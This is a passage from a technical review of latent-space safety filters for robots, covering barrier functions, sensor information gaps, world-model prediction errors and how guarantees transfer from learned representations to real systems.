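Switching to a backup policy can also stop the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) returned to the Skittles task in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. A switching filter prevented every spill in 60 trials, but the arm never lifted the bag in 62% of them. The team wanted a filter that makes the smallest sufficient correction, as a barrier function does. This requires a $V$ that distinguishes slightly risky actions from very safe ones, but an ordinary classifier's output jumps at the failure boundary and is nearly flat elsewhere. They therefore penalised steep changes in $\ell$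 during training. Combining the smoother classifier with small corrections raised safe lifts from 38% to 80%, still without spills. With either change alone, the rate stayed at 38%.

These filters assume that a failure is recognisable from the observation alone. That is true of spilled sweets, but not of every hazard.

### Where safety information can disappear

Information about safety can vanish at the sensor, which may not record it, at the encoder, which may discard it, or in the prediction, which may not carry it forward. The data-processing inequality describes what later stages can do about such a loss. Let $Y$ be the safety label, $O$ everything the sensors have recorded so far, $Z$ the latent state computed from $O$, and $\hat Z$ any prediction or score computed from $Z$. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$,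 and the entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty at the start. Then

$$I(Y;\hat Z)\ \le\ I(Y;Z)\ \le\ I(Y;O)\ \le\ H(Y).$$

The middle step holds because $Z$ adds no information about $Y$ once $O$ is known, so $I(Y;O,Z)=I(Y;O)$. The same quantity equals $I(Y;Z)+I(Y;O\mid Z)$, and the last term cannot be negative, so $I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;O)$. The same argument covers the step from $Z$ to $\hat Z$, with any proposed action held fixed. A larger value network or a better classifier can therefore preserve the information that reaches it, but it can't restore what an earlier stage lost. Recovering that information requires new data, such as another sensor's readings or earlier images that the encoder had not used.

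Information can also be present in the latent state $z$ but hard to use. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a filter that takes an image of a situation to avoid and keeps the robot away from similar situations. Comparing raw latent states often measured similarity poorly, so they trained another network on top of the encoder to extract the relevant features. That network receives only $z$, so whatever it extracts must already have been in $z$.

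Tabbara and colleagues reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons by training the image encoder along with the filter, which shows that problems can arise at the encoder. For one encoder, the average number of violations per run in a simple driving task fell from 5.0 to 0.6, and the car still reached its goal 98% of the time. In a harder driving task, violations fell from 49 to 31, but the success rate also fell, from 44% to 26%. Some of the improvement may come from making information easier to use rather than from keeping more of it. Mootz and colleagues describe another approach, which leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

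Tabbara and colleagues also found a case in which the filter failed because of the prediction. With a frozen encoder called R3M, a simulated humanoid had 1.9 violations per run when the filter evaluated the current latent state and proposed action directly, but 8.1 when it evaluated the predicted next latent state. Without any filter, it had 5.0. With another encoder, DINO, using the predicted state reduced violations from 3.5 to 1.9. R3M's latent states evidently contained useful safety information that the predictor trained on them did not preserve.

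### Hot wax and hidden rice

Kim and colleagues distinguished two ways a sensor can be inadequate. In an estimation gap, one can't tell from the observations whether the system is violating a safety limit now. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it has happened but can't be predicted from the observations.

In the wax task, the estimation gap caused the filter without infrared images to fail to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. Kim and colleagues tested the prediction gap by having the robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A camera can see grains on the plate but not inside the bottle. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. They let the robot pour from a filled bottle 50 times without intervening, and compared the models' predictions for the short action sequences that caused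 a spill. The camera-only model gave more than half of these sequences a spill probability below 20%, while the model with touch did so for only one.

In a simulated version of the wax task, a vehicle starts on a hot area and has to leave before it overheats, but the colour image shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle on the hot area, where it overheated without any image showing a burn. With infrared images, the filter moved the vehicle off in time. Solving the recursion more accurately would not have helped the colour-only filter, because it had to avoid only states in which damage was visible.

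### Measuring how much a sensor reveals

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the current safety label $Y$. By definition,

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. Nobody knows the true probability $P(Y\mid X)$, so they train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output to supply an estimate $Q(Y\mid X)$. They calibrate its probabilities on separate data and calculate its average log loss on recordings that neither it nor the encoder has seen. This loss has two parts:

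$$-\mathbb E[\log Q(Y\mid X)]=H(Y\mid X)+\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,Q(Y\mid X))\big].$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so subtracting the loss from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Apart from sampling error, a poor classifier makes the estimate too low but not too high. Dividing by $H(Y)$ rescales the result so that 1 means the observation determines $Y$.

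| Task and sensor | Normalized information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

Accuracy can be high simply because most examples are safe, so the 0.87 for colour images of wax can be misleading. For the braking car, with uniform distances and speeds, always answering "safe" is correct 83% of the time and uses no information. The best rule based on distance alone is correct 87.5% of the time, yet distance provides only 45% of the information needed to determine whether the car is safe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe examples, reveals part of this weakness. For the wax it is 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected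 from guessing.

A low score could mean that the sensor missed the information, the encoder dropped it, or the linear classifier that reads the encoder's output is too simple to find it. For the wax, the sensor is the likely cause, given the physics. The exact values are also uncertain because Kim and colleagues held out only four of their 40 wax recordings for the final evaluation.

The score also does not reveal gaps in prediction. Colour images of rice score 0.962 because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. Kim and colleagues therefore also compare the real safety labels with those the world model predicts 16 steps ahead. For rice, the average F-scores are still nearly equal, at 0.988 for the camera and 0.991 with touch. But when the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time.

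For wax, the colour model wrongly predicted overheating in 17% of safe cases, including one in which the arm was lifting the pan. This helps to explain why the colour-only filter left the pan on the hotplate. A backup policy has no basis for choosing lifting over waiting if the model rates them as equally dangerous.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to add another sensor. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both on a walking humanoid. The filter that used both had the lowest collision rate and kept the robot farthest from obstacles.

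Kim and colleagues also looked for remedies that work when the deployed robot has only a colour camera. For the wax, they used the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images but was trained to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 for the original colour-only filter.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The normalized information about the current label was 0.15, no better than before, because a colour image still doesn't show the temperature. But the F-score for predicting 16 steps ahead rose from 0.899 to 0.943, probably because the model learned from the infrared images that lifting the pan cools the wax, whatever its current temperature. The filter therefore had a good backup action but still lacked the information to determine when to use it.

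Without an infrared camera at run time, the filter intervened early and erratically. If the brightness of the infrared image rises linearly with temperature, the filter with an infrared camera intervened at about 71 °C on average, just below the limit of 72 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The filter trained with infrared but running on colour images intervened at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If a cook needed the wax at 70 °C, the robot would often take it off the heat too soon.

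For the rice-pouring task, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and used conformal calibration to set the threshold at which the filter stops a pour. They chose the threshold from 50 recorded spills so that the filter would accept at most about 12% of similar spill-causing sequences. The camera-only filter had to intervene at a predicted spill probability of 2%, while the filter with touch could wait until 24%.

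In new trials, both filters allowed 14% of the pours from a filled bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% and the camera-only filter 18%. The camera-only filter's two rates are close because filled and empty bottles look alike until rice comes out. The two cases lie on the same mixed fiber, so moving the threshold changes both rates together. Calibrating the camera-only filter therefore limited spills only by making the robot refuse most harmless pours as well.

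### Wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs

A filter can also fail when its sensors show everything that matters, because the world model's training data doesn't include what happens next. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a world model whose training data never included a car driving into a certain dangerous area. When the model predicted such a drive, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A filter that relies on this prediction would accept the action that leads into the danger.

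Their solution treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks separately to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where there was plenty of training data and to disagree where there was little. If $u$ measures the disagreement and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable value, the new safety margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

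where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. They then solve the same recursion as before, so the filter turns away before the robot enters unfamiliar territory. The measure has to evaluate the transition and not just the predicted state, since a wrong prediction can look perfectly ordinary, like the car that jumped to safety. In a test where the training data contained no failures at all, a detector that considered only latent states led to a value function that recognised 56% of unsafe states. With the disagreement measure, the figure was 95%.

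Seo and colleagues choose the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. The guarantee limits how often the filter misclassifies familiar transitions as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how many dangerous transitions the filter misses, because there are no examples of unseen failures to calibrate on. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 in the same test reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

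They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failure | Safe success | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement measure | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| With a cruder uncertainty measure | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

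The cruder measure does not separate a lack of training data from randomness in the task itself, which more data cannot remove. It prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Leaving out randomness therefore makes sense when the problem is unfamiliar input, but it also prevents the method from detecting lost information. A camera-only model can't distinguish a bottle containing rice from an empty one, so it treats the difference as random. The training data contained plenty of both, so networks trained on it can predict the same odds without being able to determine which bottle the robot is holding.

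The recursion then averages over the possible outcomes. If 70% of bottles are empty, and $V$ is 1 after a harmless pour and −1 after a spill, the average is 0.4. Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on the real arm. A filter with that threshold would allow the pour even when the bottle is full.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery zone, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement between the networks stayed low, so the filter of Seo and colleagues did not react in time, and the car hit an obstacle.

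Their own filter checks each prediction against the next observation. At every step it calculates the prediction error

$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the latent state that the world model predicted and $z_t$ the one that the encoder computes from the new observation. From the errors so far, it chooses a radius $q$ meant to cover 80% of them, and enlarges the radius when too many errors fall outside. It then judges a proposed action by the worst latent state within that radius of the prediction:

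$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min\{V(z):\ \|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q\}.$$

When the predictions are good, $q$ is small and the filter behaves almost like the original. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, $\bar V$ fell, and the filter steered away early enough to avoid the obstacle. An upper limit on $q$, set from held-out recordings, keeps the search from including latent states that don't correspond to anything real.

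Cao and Bansal replayed recordings of successful and failed attempts through four filters on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, for 480 runs in all. When images reached the world model ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the next best filter. They also changed the world model's timing or delayed its images in a simulated task where the arm must not knock over a vase. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying situations as unfamiliar.

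Cao and Bansal prove a weak guarantee about the radius. With the settings for the real arm, it holds with a probability of at least 75%, and even then it allows the prediction error to exceed the radius in up to 62% of the steps in a 100-step run. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the filter starts changing the robot's behaviour. They acknowledge that the method is reactive and doesn't formally guarantee safety. The filter can become more cautious only after an error occurs, so a single sudden error may cause a failure before the filter can adjust.

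The comparison is also between latent states, so it can reveal only errors that the encoder can represent. Suppose a colour-only world model predicts that the wax will look unchanged, and it does, even as its temperature passes 72 °C. The prediction error is then close to zero, so the radius stays small and the filter does not intervene. For some systems, certain failures are provably undetectable by any monitor that relies on the same latent states.

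## Carrying a guarantee from the representation back to the real system

A proof that a latent state never leaves its safe region covers only the latent model, not the robot's actual motion. Lutkus and colleagues worked out what else must hold for the robot to be safe too. For any smooth encoder, their conditions limit how wrong the latent model may be and restrict which latent states may count as safe.

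### Comparing the latent model with the real motion

The controller $\pi$ reads the latent state $z=E(x)$ and applies the input $u=\pi(z)$. The full system then follows $\dot x=F(x)$, where $F(x)=f(x,\pi(E(x)))$, while the latent model predicts $\dot z=f_z(z)$ under the same controller. The two motions have different numbers of variables, so comparing them requires mapping one into the other's space.

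The forward conjugacy error translates the real motion into latent space. Let $\partial E$ be the matrix of derivatives of the encoder, and $\mathcal D$ the set of full states that the guarantee should cover. The latent model is $\gamma$-forward-conjugate if

$$\sup_{x\in\mathcal D}\big\|\partial E(x)\,F(x)-f_z(E(x))\big\|\le\gamma.$$

This $\gamma$ is the model error. The backward conjugacy error translates the prediction into the full state space instead:

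$$\sup_{x\in\mathcal D}\big\|F(x)-\partial E(x)^{\dagger}f_z(E(x))\big\|\le\gamma.$$

The pseudo-inverse $\partial E^\dagger$ picks the smallest change in the full state that would produce the predicted change in the latent state.

If the encoder for the braking car keeps only the distance, the latent model has to predict a single speed for each distance, even though the real speed can be anything from 0 to 20 m/s. The best prediction is 10 m/s, which is wrong by up to 10 m/s, so the forward error is 10. The backward error also counts the change in speed, which the latent model does not predict. At full braking, the backward error reaches $\sqrt{10^2+5^2}\approx 11.2$. Motion along a fiber therefore adds to the backward error but not to the forward error. Lutkus and colleagues prove their guarantee for either error, so a designer can train the model to reduce whichever is easier.

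### Latent states that no unsafe state shares

Let $\mathcal S_x$ be the set of safe full states, and let a superscript $c$ mean "everything outside". Lutkus and colleagues define the induced latent safe set as

$$\mathcal S_z=\big(E(\mathcal S_x^c)\big)^c.$$

To construct $\mathcal S_z$, one encodes every unsafe state and removes the resulting latent states from the latent space. As Mootz and colleagues put it, one unsafe state removes its whole fiber, which is the set of all full states that share its latent state. Any full state whose latent state lies in $\mathcal S_z$ is therefore safe, although many safe states may have latent states outside it. For the braking car with only its distance kept, $\mathcal S_z$ is again the set of distances from 40 m upward.

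### What the model error costs

Now take a barrier function $h$ on the latent space that satisfies the usual inequality for the latent model,

$$\nabla h(z)\cdot f_z(z)\ \ge\ -\alpha h(z),$$

with a constant $\alpha>0$. To find out how $h$ changes when the real system moves, differentiate $h(E(x))$ and split the real motion into the predicted part and the error:

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(E(x))=\nabla h\cdot f_z(E(x))+\nabla h\cdot\big(\partial E(x)F(x)-f_z(E(x))\big).$$

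The first term is at least $-\alpha h$. In the second, the gradient has length at most $L$, the Lipschitz constant of $h$, and the bracket has length at most $\gamma$, so the term can't be lower than $-L\gamma$. Together,

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(E(x))\ \ge\ -\alpha h(E(x))-L\gamma.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at $h=-L\gamma/\alpha$, so a system that starts at or above this value can't fall below it. The real system may therefore leave the set $\{h\ge0\}$, but only by a known amount. It is safe if the larger set $\{h\ge-L\gamma/\alpha\}$ lies inside $\mathcal S_z$.

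With $L=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=4$, the margin is $0.5\cdot1/4=0.125$. The model error can lower $h$ by up to 0.5 per second. At $h=-0.125$, the barrier inequality requires $h$ to rise by at least $4\cdot0.125=0.5$ per second in the latent model, which offsets the largest possible error.

The 0.125 is in units of $h$. If $h$ is half the distance to an obstacle in metres, 0.125 corresponds to 0.25 m. Redefining $h$ as the whole distance doubles both $L$ and the margin, but the margin still corresponds to 0.25 m, which is $\gamma/\alpha$.

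A larger $\alpha$ reduces the margin, but the barrier inequality must also hold just outside $\{h\ge0\}$, where it requires $h$ to increase. At the edge of the larger set, the controller must always be able to raise $h$ at the rate $L\gamma$, the worst-case rate at which model error can lower it. If it can't, no value of $\alpha$ works. In discrete time the margin has the same formula, but $\alpha$ is at most 1, so the margin is at least $L\gamma$.

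### Two cars

Lutkus and colleagues tested the margin on two simulated cars that must stay 4.5 units apart. The full state has six variables, the position and heading of each car. A hand-written encoder keeps three of these dimensions, two for the cars' relative position and one for the heading of the car that the filter controls. The other car drives straight at a speed of 1, and the latent model treats that car's heading as a known constant.

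The latent model leaves out a disturbance of strength up to 1, so $\gamma=1$. The barrier function is the distance between the cars minus a target, which gives $L=1$, and with $\alpha=2$ the margin is 0.5. The filter is therefore set to keep the cars 5 apart. In the simulation, the disturbance pushed the cars together at full strength, and the controlled car still reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 to the other car.

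This is a clean test of the model-error margin, but the encoder loses nothing that affects safety. The latent state includes the distance between the cars, so no fiber mixes safe and unsafe states. The car is also unrealistically agile because the printed equations divide by the wheel radius when they should multiply by it. With a wheel radius of 0.02 and a top wheel speed of 5, the car can move at about 300 units per second. With the correct factor, it would reach only about 0.1, too slow to get out of the other car's way. The example therefore depends on this error, although the theorem does not.

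### Why stability transfers only partly

Engineers often want a system to settle at a target, besides staying safe. The corresponding certificate is a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and shrinks as the system moves. In discrete time, suppose that $V$ shrinks by at least a factor $\rho<1$ at each step of the latent model. The model error can add up to $L\gamma$ per step, so on the real system

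$$V(E(x_{t+1}))\ \le\ \rho\,V(E(x_t))+L\gamma,$$

and $V$ eventually settles at or below $L\gamma/(1-\rho)$.

But a small $V$ means only that the latent state is close to zero. For example, an encoder for a pole balanced on a cart might keep only the pole's angle and rotation rate. If the pole stays exactly upright while the cart rolls away at constant speed, the latent state is exactly zero, but the cart's position grows without limit. Lutkus and colleagues show that for any encoder with fewer outputs than inputs, the full state can always change in some direction without changing the latent state, at least to first order.

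The cart-pole experiment used a trained encoder from four variables to two, along with a trained latent model, controller and Lyapunov function $V$. The estimates $L=25.60$, $\gamma=0.0183$ and $\rho=0.85$ give a final level of 3.13. The largest level set of $V$ that fit inside the examined region was at 6.71. If these estimates are right, a cart-pole that starts with $V$ at or below 6.71 ends up with $V$ at or below 3.13. Computing the effect of the error directly, instead of multiplying two worst cases, lowered the final level to 1.93.

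The simulated cart-pole did better than either figure. It settled at the upright position from a much larger set of starting states than the theorem covers. It also kept converging even where the latent state was already zero, which the theory doesn't explain.

The problem affects safety proofs less, because they only have to show that the system stays away from unsafe states. But this advantage has limits. In the example of the pole on its cart, if the track has an end, every combination of pole angle and rotation rate is compatible with a cart that has already run off it. Every fiber then contains an unsafe state, so the induced safe set is empty.

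### What someone has to check in the full state space

A latent proof checks the barrier inequality in few dimensions, but $\gamma$ is the worst-case error over full states. The number of grid points needed to evaluate it therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables in the full system. With ten grid points per variable, the cart-pole needs $10^4$ points and a system with 16 variables needs $10^{16}$.

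Lutkus and colleagues used a grid for the cart-pole and acknowledge that the result is an illustration, not a rigorous verification. A grid can miss a peak in the error between its points unless one also bounds how quickly the error varies. Random samples establish even less. If 1,000 random states all have an error below 0.02, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of states exceed 0.02, but a controller could keep the system in those states much of the time.

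Enlarging $\mathcal D$ tends to increase $\gamma$, but if $\mathcal D$ is too small, the system may leave it, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Lutkus and colleagues found it hard to train a cart-pole model that was accurate over a large enough region.

The induced safe set also depends on the full system, because computing it requires finding the image of every unsafe state. For the two cars, the set follows from the encoder's formula. For a trained network, computing it is a separate verification problem, and the resulting set may be very small. The definition counts unsafe states even if the system could never reach them, which can make the set smaller than necessary.

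A low model error does not rule this out. Mootz and colleagues constructed a system with $\gamma=0$ in which every fiber contains an unsafe state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a non-empty set inside $\mathcal S_z$, but training only for accurate latent predictions would never reveal the problem. They therefore add a second margin for how much safety varies along a fiber.

### A convex encoder and a graph of cells

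Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, object that Lutkus and colleagues have no sound way to determine which latent states belong to the region of interest. Their own method computes such latent regions for a trained encoder. It uses recorded transitions to check whether a system, whose equations may be unknown, reaches a goal region while avoiding unsafe ones.

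They also stop treating the latent model as a function with one output. Suppose that $x$ becomes $x+y$ and $y$ becomes $0.1x-y$ at each step, and that the encoder keeps $z=x+y$. The next latent state is then $1.1x$. From $z=1$ the system moves to 1.1 if it started at $(1,0)$ and to 0 if it started at $(0,1)$. Reed and colleagues therefore learn a set of possible next latent states, which should contain the outcome for every state on the fiber. The method has four steps:

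1. They restrict the encoder to a convex network whose fibers are each in one piece. If the system's motion is continuous, the possible next latent states then also form one piece, which a learned interval can cover without including large gaps. Convexity also makes it easier to determine where a region of full states ends up in latent space.
2. They map the unsafe regions by encoding many sampled states, drawing the smallest convex shape around the results and enlarging it by a small amount $\epsilon$, chosen so that the shape contains the true image with high probability. For the goal they do the opposite and keep only latent states to which no state outside the goal maps. Both choices err on the side of caution.
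3. They learn the motion with a Gaussian process, which gives an error estimate with each prediction. Its inputs are $z$ and an extra coordinate $c$, which stands for the position on the fiber. Letting $c$ take all its values produces the whole set of possible next latent states, and the error bound enlarges it.
4. They divide the latent space into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to every cell that the enlarged set touches. A cell passes if every path from it reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

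If a cell passes, every full state that the encoder maps into it satisfies the requirement, with a stated confidence. The graph resembles the one in MORALS, where the arrows covered only the latent model's possible transitions. Here they also allow for the model's error and the spread along the fiber. A cell from which both safe and unsafe trajectories start therefore shouldn't pass, although the method may wrongly label it as never able to satisfy the requirement.

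Reed and colleagues applied the method to four cases, repeating each five times. The last column gives the average share of the latent area that passed.

| System | Variables | Time to build the graph | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying rotation | 3 to 2 | 495 s | 99.999% |
| Same, with redundant variables | 6 to 2 | 1,817 s | 100% |
| Same, with an obstacle | 6 to 2 | 4,227 s | 47% |
| Robot with range sensor | 26 to 2 | 6,239 s | 48% |

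For the six-variable system without an obstacle, a coarse graph in the original space took 3,064 seconds to build and verified only states that were already in the goal. With the obstacle, the caution in step 2 led the method to mislabel some cells. About 60% of simulated trajectories from cells labelled as never satisfying the requirement reached the goal safely.

In the 26-variable case, a robot moves on a plane among obstacles. Its state consists of two position coordinates and 24 distance readings from a range sensor, and a neural network steers it using these readings and the direction to the goal. The trained latent space looks like a flipped and scaled map of the plane. Almost half of this space passed, and the graph took just under two hours to build. The method is useful because it can handle the neural network controller without examining its internals. However, while the obstacles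 and the goal stay fixed, the position determines all 24 readings, so a two-variable description of this robot need not lose any information. The three-variable system, in which every variable matters, is better evidence that the method can handle an actual loss of information.

The stated confidence of at least 99.99% covers only the sampling in step 2. The bound on the learned motion assumes that the true motion is smooth enough for the chosen Gaussian process, with a known limit on its irregularity, and that training has found an adequate extra coordinate $c$. The range readings do not vary smoothly, because they jump at the edges of obstacles. Reed and colleagues argue that the extra coordinate covers these jumps but makes the result more cautious.

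Their formula for $\epsilon$ also looks too optimistic in many dimensions. Suppose the region is a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the encoder keeps the first two coordinates. The projections of half a million uniform samples then typically reach only about 0.8 from the centre, because almost no samples have most of their length in those two coordinates. The true image has radius 1, but the formula enlarges the sampled shape by only 0.0002. In the experiments, they sampled only states with physically consistent readings, which leaves far fewer directions to cover, so the robot's result may be unaffected. Anyone who applies the formula to a region with many independent variables should recompute it.

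### Barrier functions for uncertain measurements

The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues takes the true state as the encoder's input. In practice a robot estimates its state from sensors, and control theorists had already worked on that error for ordinary barrier functions. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimate $\hat x$ differs from the true state by at most $\varepsilon$. They then require

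$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-\varepsilon\,(c_1+c_2\|u\|)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ bound how quickly the terms of the barrier condition change with the state. The size of the input appears because a larger input magnifies any difference between its effect at the true state and its effect at the estimate. An ordinary barrier function may fail this stricter condition, in which case the method can't guarantee anything until the error is smaller.

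Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway with a learned camera model, trained on 800 labelled images, and assumed an error limit of $\varepsilon=0.2$. An ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter didn't. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the limit. They point out that the theory needs an error bound at every state, whereas machine learning research mostly studies average errors. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later combined the method with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

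Larger state estimation errors remain difficult to handle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides existing filters into two kinds. Some evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state and subtract a correction, but they tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Others look for one input that is safe for every possible state. If the robot might be on either side of an obstacle's centre line, steering left suits some of those states and steering right suits the others, so the robot may hesitate or stop.

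The compromise filter takes the worst case only for the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the input. In 1,000 simulated flights at an error level of 0.3, a 12-variable quadrotor collided in 17.7% with an ordinary filter and in 3.8 to 15.7% with three filters that apply a correction at the estimate. With the compromise filter it never collided, and each step took 2.3 milliseconds. A filter that covers every possible state also prevented all collisions, but it took 45 milliseconds per step, and the quadrotor failed to reach the goal in time in 2% of flights. A faster, learned version of the compromise also avoided every collision in simulation, though without a guarantee. On a four-legged robot, the learned version was safe in 10 of 10 runs, against 7 of 10 for an ordinary filter. If the choice of filter made no difference, all three collisions would fall among the ordinary filter's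 runs about 10% of the time, so the robot runs are weaker evidence than the simulations.

Dean and colleagues also assume that the measurement determines the state uniquely, so the only problem is an imperfect estimate. This assumption fails for a colour camera pointed at hot wax and for an encoder with mixed fibers.

### Passing a set of states through the encoder

In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) carried the worst case over possible states into latent space. They describe the uncertain state as a zonotope, a set defined by a centre and line segments along which the state may vary. Each linear layer of the encoder maps one zonotope exactly to another. For each nonlinear layer, they use a linear approximation and add enough segments to cover its error. The resulting latent zonotope contains the latent state of every possible full state.

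Their certificates are linear, $h(z)=w\cdot z+b$, so the lowest value over the zonotope has a simple formula:

$$h_{\min}=w\cdot c+b-\sum_j|w\cdot g_j|,$$

where $c$ is the centre and the $g_j$ are the segments. If $h$ is 0.05 at the centre and two segments can lower it by 0.03 and 0.04, the worst value is −0.02. A filter that checks only the centre would accept this situation.

Wu and colleagues simulated a quadrotor carrying a load on a rigid rod through a gate 1.2 m square. The encoder reduces the system's 16 variables to eight. Three certificates cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. During training, they penalised large latent zonotopes, because otherwise the zonotopes grew until the worst case was useless. They also trained the encoder to preserve six quantities they knew to be important, such as the load's clearance.

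The quadrotor passed through the gate without a collision from all five starting situations when the filter used the whole set, from one when the filter used only the centre, and from two when the filter subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031. The fixed margin failed because uncertainty affects the certificates by very different amounts. On average, it lowered the vertical certificate by 0.070, the sideways one by 0.017 and the energy one by 0.006, so a margin of 0.031 is too small for the first and larger than necessary for the others. The full calculation takes 0.92 milliseconds, well within the 20-millisecond control step.

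In 135 of 3,324 evaluations (4.1%), the centre had a non-negative value but the worst case was negative. Wu and colleagues count these as false assurances of safety. In one situation, with the load swinging at 30° and the gate 4 m away, the last false assurance came 0.52 seconds into the flight. The quadrotor that relied on the centre hit the gate at 1.32 seconds, which fits their explanation that it reacted too late. The 4.1% counts cases in which some state in the set has a negative certificate, and the zonotope is somewhat larger than the true set, so the figure is not a rate of actual danger. The certificates are linear functions fitted to examples, so a non-negative value is only an estimate that the quadrotor will clear the gate.

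Wu and colleagues report that the formal guarantee also fails for this model. Their allowance for prediction error covers 99.5% of their data. At 50 steps per second, an error exceeds it once every four seconds on average. The theorem requires an allowance for the worst case, and the largest model error among 547 test steps was 2.46. The allowance for the vertical certificate was 0.36, but an error of 2.46 could require up to 2.69. The remaining margins for the three certificates were −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67, and the guarantee requires all three to be non-negative. Wu and colleagues attribute the large errors mostly to extreme swings of the load near the edge of the training data, where a linear latent model is too simple. Without the guarantee, the evidence that the quadrotor is safer consists of five simulated flights.

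Better sensors would shrink the zonotope, and perfect ones would reduce it to a point. Mootz and colleagues note that a fiber wouldn't shrink, because its size depends on the encoder, not on measurement accuracy.

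## When the discarded information rules out a guarantee

An encoder can have an exact latent model and still put states that differ greatly in safety on the same fiber. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues asked when such a fiber rules out every latent certificate, and how much a certificate guarantees when one exists. The answer depends mainly on whether the discarded variables settle down or grow over time.

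### A failure that leaves no trace in the latent state

Their example has two variables. The encoder keeps only the first, so $z=x_1$, and the system is safe while $h\ge0$:

$$h=1-x_1-\ell x_2,\qquad \dot x_1=c\,x_2+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-a\,x_2+b\,x_1.$$

The constant $c$ sets how strongly the hidden variable $x_2$ affects the visible variable $x_1$, and $a$ sets how fast $x_2$ decays. Take $c=0$, so that $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$, and $a=-1$, so that $x_2$ grows. Let $\ell=0.5$, and suppose the controller applies no input and $x_1$ starts at 0. Then $x_1$ stays at 0, while $x_2(t)=x_2(0)\,e^t$.

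If $x_2$ starts at 0, $h$ stays at 1 and the system is safe forever. If $x_2$ starts at 0.1, then $h=1-0.05\,e^t$, which becomes negative after about three seconds and keeps falling without limit. The latent state and the input are zero throughout both runs.

A latent certificate $\phi$ has to satisfy $\phi(z)\le h(x)$ for every reachable state $x$ on the fiber over $z$. Here $\phi(0)$ would have to be at most $1-0.05\,e^t$ for all $t$. This bound decreases without limit as $t$ grows, so no real number satisfies it, and no certificate exists regardless of the training method or formula used for $\phi$.

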